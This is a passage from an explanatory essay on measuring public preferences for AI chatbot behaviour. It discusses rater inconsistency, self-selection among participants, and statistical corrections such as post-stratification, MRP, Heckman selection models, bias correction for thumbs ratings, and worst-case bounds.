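They looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, the dataset of conversations rated by Prolific members, and in PluriHarms, in which people rated prompts for harm from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

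The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem. All 673 pairs of ratings came from 100 people judging only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. Even for the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request in different words.

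In PRISM, one participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classify this as a non-attitude, because people don't hold deep convictions about greetings. They put 25 of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges (57%) in this category, but that share can't be generalized to all ratings, since it covers only the inconsistent ones. PRISM's participants also saw several replies to their opening message at once, so they may have rated a plain greeting lower when it appeared next to a better one.

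The researchers then removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, and the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores averaging 13 points higher than the less consistent half did. The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the shift caused by removing inconsistent raters, but if the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

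Removing inconsistent people in response to the 18.6% would be another form of selection, and a risky one. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency. The remaining raters could therefore match the population on all of these characteristics and still see more harm than those removed. The filter would then have changed the balance of opinion, and a table of participants' characteristics would not show the change.

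Consistency doesn't prove careful thought either. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which might explain part of the link between consistency and high harm scores. In Ruth's town, an opponent who rejects every piece of advice would pass any test of consistency. If the filter kept 95 of the 100 opponents but only 450 of the 900 supporters, it would discard half of the indifferent majority the developer had paid to recruit, and the opponents' share would rise from 10% to 17%.

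Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering produces better reward models. Until someone answers it, a developer could repeat a few items for every rater and publish the results with and without the raters who answered inconsistently. Filtering doesn't matter if the two versions agree, but if they differ on nearly a fifth of the items, as they did here, the developer should not present either version as what people want.

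### "No preference", information and deliberation

The easiest remedy is to let people say that they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results shift dramatically when people can answer "I don't know". In Ruth's town, the developer would record 100 people against the rule, 500 for it and 400 with no preference, which describes the town accurately. If the developer then dropped the 400 and reported 17% against, it would again be describing only people with opinions.

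The option also gives tired participants an easy way to avoid choosing, and people who lack confidence may pick it even when they have a view. A man who has never used a chatbot might think he isn't qualified to judge its answers, yet be quite sure he doesn't want one advising his teenage daughter. It would help to offer separate answers for "I'd be happy with either" and "I don't know enough to say", because only people who choose the second are asking for more information.

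Giving people information first helps them form a view, but their answers then no longer reflect what the public currently thinks, as with Meta's forum. When Climate Assembly UK began, only 9.5% of its members thought they knew a lot or a great deal about climate change. Elstub and colleagues found that members' knowledge grew and that, by the end, they thought the net zero target was more achievable.

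Whoever writes the briefing can also influence the answers, particularly those of people who are making up their minds as they read. A developer could give different briefings to random halves of its sample and compare the results. Short explanations may also not be enough, as Anthropic found in its pilots. By comparison, Climate Assembly UK ran over six weekends.

Deliberation goes further, because people have to give reasons and listen to those of others. Elstub and colleagues rated most of the assembly's discussions very good, and members said that hearing from experts and from each other had influenced them. Of the 108 members, 103 were present at the last weekend. But more people decline an invitation when the exercise is more demanding, so deliberation makes self-selection worse even though it improves the answers. It is also far too slow for rating thousands of chatbot answers. Even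 if nobody refused, a random sample of 110 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

A developer could combine methods by asking a large random sample one short question, with a "no preference" option, and having a small assembly draft the rule. If the assembly's members answered the same question when they were recruited, the developer could compare their answers with the larger sample's before they had learned about the issue. A gap at that point would suggest that the assembly had attracted unusual people, while a gap that appeared later would reflect what members had heard and discussed.

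## Reweighting the answers of those who took part

Home visits and citizens' assemblies are expensive, so many organisers have only the answers they already collected and a few facts about the population. They can correct some participation bias by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. Every weighting method relies on an assumption about how the people who didn't take part would have answered, and most also make the result less precise.

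### Weighting by group

In another hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 200 use AI often. A proposed rule for chatbots has the support of 80% of these frequent users and 30% of the other 800, so 400 adults, or 40%, favour it. When a developer asks for opinions, 40 frequent users and 20 of the others take part. If the participants in each group think like the rest of their group, 38 of the 60 favour the rule, a raw result of 63%.

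Post-stratification corrects this by sorting participants into groups after they have answered and giving each person a weight:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the participants

Frequent users make up 20% of the town but two thirds of the participants, so each gets a weight of 0.3. The others make up 80% of the town and one third of the participants, so each gets 2.4. The weighted number of supporters is 32 × 0.3 + 6 × 2.4 = 24 out of 60, or 40%, which is correct.

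Now suppose that among the 800 others, supporters are more likely to join than opponents. Twenty people from this group still take part, but 12 of them favour the rule. The weights don't change, because they depend only on how many people from each group took part. The weighted result is 64%, although true support is still 40%.

| Who joins from the 800 others | Supporters among the 20 who join | Raw result | Weighted result | True support |
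|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical members of the group | 6 | 63% | 40% | 40% |
| Supporters more readily | 12 | 73% | 64% | 40% |
| Opponents much more readily | 1 | 55% | 20% | 40% |

Post-stratification assumes that within each group, the people who stayed away think like the people who took part. In the second row, the answers are missing not at random, so the assumption is false. The developer can't tell, because a town where 60% of the others favoured the rule would produce the same 60 answers.

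Weighting still helped in the second row, where it cut the error from 33 points to 24, but it increased the error in the third. The raw result there had too many frequent users and too many opponents among the other participants. These two biases partly cancelled, and weighting removed only the first. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, cite a 1998 analysis showing that conventional weighting can worsen bias in this way when nothing is known about the people who didn't respond.

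A developer could divide the town by age and education as well as AI use. That may work if the participants in each smaller group are typical of that group, but the measured characteristics left most of the gap between the Prolific and Ipsos samples unexplained.

Even when weighting removes the bias, it increases the margin of error. The 20 people who seldom use AI now determine 80% of the result, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, compared with 12 for a random sample of 60. The increase is smaller when the sample needs less correction. In a 2024 New York Times/Siena College poll, the survey's design and weighting together raised the margin from 2.5 points to 2.8.

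Developers can apply similar weights to training data. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, started with 3,000 tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not. They simulated a population in which half the people were quicker than average to see offence and half were slower. Then they removed half of the quicker group's labels, which left each tweet with three labels from that group and six from the slower group. They corrected the imbalance by duplicating the quicker group's remaining labels.

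The models trained on unbalanced labels were worse at predicting what share of people would call a tweet offensive. Copying the labels made the predictions about as accurate as those of a model trained on the full, balanced set. But all the models predicted the yes-or-no label about equally well. The same could happen with a reward model, whose scores depend on the share of people who prefer one answer to another. A developer who checks only which answer scores higher might not notice that the predicted shares are wrong.

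For hate speech, which was rarer in the data, copying labels had no clear benefit except on tweets that people disagreed about. The experiment also resembles the first row of the table, because Eckman and colleagues removed labels at random within the quicker group. In practice, annotators who don't take part might differ from those who do, and copying the labels of those who do adds no new opinions.

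### Weighting by each person's chance of taking part

Inverse-probability weighting gives each participant a weight of 1 divided by their chance of taking part, the same rule that Flanigan and colleagues used to fill assembly seats. In the new town, 20% of frequent users and 2.5% of the others took part, so each participant who is a frequent user counts for 5 people and each of the other participants counts for 40. In the first case, weighting gives 40% again.

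The method is more useful when the developer knows many things about everyone it invited. A regression can use all this information to estimate each person's chance of taking part, without sorting people into groups. For example, a chatbot company could use its logs to estimate how likely each user is to rate an answer from how often she logs in, what she asks about and how long her conversations last.

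As with the assembly seats, reweighting requires two conditions: everyone must have some chance of taking part, and that chance must depend only on recorded characteristics. Users who have closed their accounts have no chance. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, a study of surveys in seven African countries, notes that researchers can't verify the second condition from the data. People may refuse an HIV test because they suspect they have the virus, just as people may refuse to rate chatbots because they dislike them.

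Even when the assumption holds, groups that are very reluctant to take part can make the reweighted result unstable. If only one in 200 people like Ruth takes part, that person's answer counts for 200 people. In a town of 1,000, the result would move by 20 percentage points if she changed her mind. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the result more stable but brings back some of the bias.

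### Using a model for small groups

Dividing people by more characteristics makes it more plausible that each group's participants are typical of that group, but the groups soon become too small to give a reliable average. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) deals with this in two steps. First, a regression estimates each group's opinion from its characteristics. The fewer participants a group has, the more its estimate depends on similar groups rather than on its own average. The analyst then averages the estimates, weighting each by the group's share of the population.

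Wang, Rothschild and colleagues tried this in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, using an opt-in poll that 345,858 people answered on the Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, although he lost the election.

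The researchers divided voters into 176,256 groups by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which left an average of two respondents per group. After MRP, their estimate on the day before the election was 0.6 percentage points from the result, and the average error across the states and Washington, DC was 2.5 points.

This is strong evidence that a large self-selected sample can be useful. But Wang and colleagues knew how their respondents had voted last time, which is an unusually good guide to how they would vote again. They also knew the size of each group from an exit poll of 101,638 voters. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), a review of such methods, cites evidence that the choice of characteristics matters more than the choice of model. AI developers have no past vote to adjust by, but they could use people's experience of AI instead. They would need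 population totals from a large random survey, which some people would also refuse to take.

MRP makes the same assumption about participants within each group as post-stratification does, and also assumes that small groups follow the pattern of similar ones. It usually gives steadier results than averaging each small group separately, but the second assumption can introduce bias. Suppose young people and teachers both tend to like chatbots, but young teachers dislike them. If only two young teachers take part, the estimate for their group will mostly reflect other people's opinions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that groups with few Xbox respondents may have had strong self-selection problems. For example, 70-year-old women who answer polls on a games console may differ from most women their age.

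### Modelling the decision to take part

The economist James Heckman proposed a different approach in the 1970s. His selection model allows for a link between participation and opinion that the measured characteristics don't explain, and tries to estimate it. The model has two parts:

willingness to take part = effect of measured characteristics + effect of an incentive + unmeasured influences

opinion = effect of measured characteristics + unmeasured influences

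If the unmeasured influences on participation and on opinion are correlated, people who take part differ in opinion from similar people who don't. To estimate the correlation reliably, the analyst needs something that changes participation without changing opinion, such as a randomly assigned payment. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, recommends randomised features of this kind because ordinary weighting doesn't correct for nonresponse that depends on the answer.

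In Ruth's town, where 10% of adults oppose letting the chatbot give advice, offering $50 instead of $5 lowered opposition among those who answered from 62.5% to 17%. The drop suggests that people who are reluctant to answer mostly favour letting it give advice. But about three quarters of adults wouldn't answer even for $50, so the data don't include their opinions. The standard selection model fills this gap by assuming that the unmeasured influences follow a joint normal distribution, a two-dimensional version of the bell curve. Fitted to these numbers, the model estimates opposition at about 4%. This is closer to the true 10% than the 24% from pooling all the answers, but it is still less than half the true figure because the town's opinions don't follow the assumed curve.

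*Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* (McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen, 2018) applied selection models to HIV testing in rural South Africa. In 2010, 45% of the women contacted agreed to a test. Late in the year, interviewers began offering households a food voucher. Among women who received one, 58% agreed, compared with 42% of the rest. Women tested after receiving a voucher were more likely to have HIV than those tested without one, which suggests that infected women had been more likely to refuse.

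| Method | Estimated share of women with HIV | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the women tested | 27% | 26–28% |
| Fill in missing results from measured characteristics | 28% | 28–29% |
| Standard selection model, using the voucher | 33% | 23–42% |
| Selection model with a different curve, using the voucher | 39% | 31–47% |
| Make no assumption about the women not tested | No single estimate | 12–68% |

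Allowing for a link between infection and refusal widened the interval from about one point to 19. The one-point interval was narrow only because it was calculated as if no such link existed. Changing the curve moved the estimate by six points, with the same women and the same voucher. McGovern and colleagues also used the fact that some interviewers persuaded more people than others, and settled on 37%. They acknowledge that the voucher wasn't randomised, since which households got it depended on when interviewers visited.

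Without anything like the voucher, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. The correction may then track the measured characteristics so closely that the model can't separate their effects, a problem known as collinearity. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, strongly recommends checking for collinearity before choosing how to fit the model. *Is the Magic Still There*, a review of criminology research, warns that researchers have often misapplied Heckman's original two-step method, for instance by using it on yes-or-no outcomes. A choice between two chatbot answers also has only two possible values, so a developer would need a version of the method built for such outcomes.

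The correction may not matter for every question. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs et al., 2026) applied a selection model to questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. The estimated correlation between reluctance to respond and opinion ranged from almost zero to about 0.5. Adjusting for it changed the results substantially for a few attitude questions and hardly at all for most. Questions about chatbots could fall into either group.

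### A correction for thumbs ratings

A chatbot's feedback buttons produce very little information to correct. In the earlier example, a chatbot gave 10,000 answers and received 27 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. That chatbot is in the first row below, but very different ones could have received the same ratings:

| Share of answers that are good | Share of good answers rated | Share of bad answers rated | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
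|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3% | 3% | 27 | 30 |
| 50% | 0.54% | 0.6% | 27 | 30 |
| 20% | 1.35% | 0.375% | 27 | 30 |

The developer knows two numbers, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down per 10,000 answers, but has three unknowns to work out: the chatbot's quality and the two rating rates. Statisticians call such a problem unidentified. Collecting ratings on a million answers would give more precise counts, and all three rows would still fit them. The developer needs to know how the two rating rates compare:

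good answers ÷ bad answers = (thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down) × (rating rate for bad answers ÷ rating rate for good answers)

If bad answers are ten times as likely as good ones to get a rating, the ratio of good to bad answers is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so 90% of the answers are good. If they are 2.5 times as likely, 69% are good.

In May 2026, Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tested whether rough knowledge of the rating rates is enough. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored each answer, and counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as good. Software sorted the answers by topic and discarded nearly half because they didn't clearly fit one. For the remaining 10,232, they hid the GPT-4 labels from the models and simulated users who rated some answers and ignored the rest. Response rates varied by topic, and in most runs users were more likely to rate bad answers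 than good ones.

The researchers then tried to recover the true share of good answers, 62.5%, from the simulated ratings. Their best model used priors, which are advance assumptions about which values are likely. It assumed that users rate roughly 7% of good answers and are roughly 2.5 times as likely to rate bad ones, but allowed for both figures to be far off. A similar model had only weak priors about these rates.

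| Highest ratio between the two rating rates | Raw average | Weighting by topic | Weak priors | Informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The figures are errors in percentage points. The informed model was off by 4 to 13 points across the whole range. At ratios up to 10, the four models without informed priors, including the one in the table, were off by 22 to 33. The paper's abstract gives the error of raw averages as 25 to 43 points, but in its results the error was 2.5 points when users were equally likely to rate good and bad answers. In that run the informed model did worse than no correction, because it adjusted for a bias that didn't exist.

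Weighting by topic worked almost perfectly in the same run because only topic affected whether users responded. It failed once dissatisfaction also affected response rates, just as post-stratification failed when supporters within a group were more likely to join.

In 50 repeated simulations with a ratio of up to 10, the informed model's 95% interval contained the true value every time, but it was typically about 40 points wide. A developer could use the interval to reject the raw average, but not to tell whether a new model had improved by five points.

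The informed model also had an advantage in the simulation. The 7% in its priors was exactly the average baseline response rate, and 2.5 was close to the typical ratio of about 3 in the main test. A company with real users would have to find these numbers elsewhere. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting them from a dashboard of thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, assuming that about half of all answers are good. For the 27 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, that gives a ratio of 1.11. Putting 1.11 into the formula returns the 50% that the developer assumed.

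The researchers argue that their method is not circular, because the priors are wide enough to allow for any plausible level of quality. Wide priors do protect the developer from false confidence, but the estimate still starts from a guess about the quality it is meant to measure. A better source would be what they call an anchor set, a small sample of answers whose quality people have judged directly. If the sample is drawn at random from all answers, the developer also learns about those that nobody had rated.

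The paper also mentions a deployed system where quality was 34% according to raw feedback, while the "recovered true quality" was 83%. These figures come from Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, an earlier publication that shares an author with the Cisco paper, so they aren't independent confirmation. The recovered figure also depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. Ignoring differences between topics, correcting the 34% gives 83% if bad answers are about 9.5 times as likely as good ones to get a rating, but 56% if they are 2.5 times as likely.

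### Reporting what the answers can't rule out

A developer can also leave the missing answers blank and work out the lowest and highest possible results. In Ruth's town, 30 of the 48 people who took part opposed the rule, and 952 people gave no answer. If none of the 952 oppose the rule, opposition is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. If all of them do, it is 982 out of 1,000, or 98.2%. These are called worst-case bounds, and the gap between them always equals the share of people who didn't answer, here 95.2%.

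Dominitz and Manski did the same calculation for the New York Times/Siena poll, whose callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532, about 1.4%. Among those who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a margin of error of 2.5 points before the adjustment for design and weighting. With no assumption about nonrespondents, the result becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Weighting by age or education can't narrow this range, because it adds no information about what nonrespondents think.

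A range this wide may be too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 and gave them up because they were often too conservative. Election polls are also usually much more accurate than the 49 points either way that the bounds allow. But pollsters can check their methods against election results, and AI developers have no such check.

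*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a "vast middle ground" between making no assumptions and assuming enough to get a single answer. Dominitz and Manski illustrate this middle ground with the poll. If between 30% and 70% of the people who didn't respond prefer Trump, the margin of error falls from 49.3 points to 19.7. If their support for him is between 0 and 10 points lower than respondents' support, the estimate becomes 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points.

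A narrower range can be trusted only if the assumption behind it holds. Suppose Ruth's developer assumes that people who stayed away differ from participants by at most 20 points. Opposition would then lie between 43% and 82%, a wide range that still excludes the true figure of 10%. A weaker assumption, that people who stayed away are no more opposed than those who took part, gives a range of 3% to 62.5%. This includes the true figure but doesn't show which side has a majority.

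The developer can also calculate how strong the bias would have to be to change the decision, a form of sensitivity analysis. In the second case from the start of this section, weighting gave 64% support, but that majority would disappear if, among people who seldom use AI, supporters were just over twice as likely as opponents to take part. Readers can then judge whether a twofold difference is plausible. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) suggests future research on sensitivity analysis and bounds of this kind for preference data.

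### Adding a small follow-up sample

A few answers from people who stayed away can narrow the bounds far more than many answers from new volunteers. If twice as many people in Ruth's town volunteered at the same relative rates, the developer would have 96 answers, and opposition could still be anywhere from 6% to 96.4%.

By contrast, the random follow-up of refusers described earlier left a range of only 8% to 39%, even though a third of them refused again. The width of such a range follows a simple rule:

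width = share who didn't take part at first × share of the follow-up sample who still refuse

In that example, the range was 95.2% × one third, or about 32 percentage points wide. If only 10% refuse, it narrows to about 9.5 points. Suppose the developer follows up 100 people, of whom 90 answer and seven oppose the rule. Opposition in the town would be between about 10% and 19%. Allowing for chance in such a small follow-up sample widens the range to roughly 5% to 26%. Coppock et al. (2017) developed this combination of a follow-up sample and worst-case bounds for randomised experiments in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, and showed how to calculate confidence intervals for it.

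This method depends on getting most of the follow-up sample to answer. Smith (2009), in *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey*, describes a survey of nurses that had response rates of 27% in California and 39% in Pennsylvania. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,300 nurses who hadn't replied, offered them money and sent a shorter questionnaire, and 91% answered. Smith attributes this mainly to the shorter questionnaire. A developer who asked for written reasons for twenty rankings would probably get a much lower response rate.

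In California, the nurses who answered only the follow-up were more often men (10.6%, against 6.0% of the original respondents) and less often white (65%, against 71%). But in both states the two groups gave their hospitals the same average ratings. Judging by participants' characteristics alone, a reader would have suspected a bias in these ratings that didn't exist. The groups did differ on some other questions. For example, the original respondents in California were somewhat more likely to feel used up at the end of the working day.

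Combining the follow-up with the original sample also added random error, because Smith had to let a few hundred follow-up answers represent tens of thousands of nurses who never replied. For the share of men in California, removing the bias more than made up for this, and the total error fell by about 70%. For the hospital ratings there was no bias to remove, so the combined estimate had more than four times the error of the original one. The researchers needed the follow-up to find out which estimates were biased.
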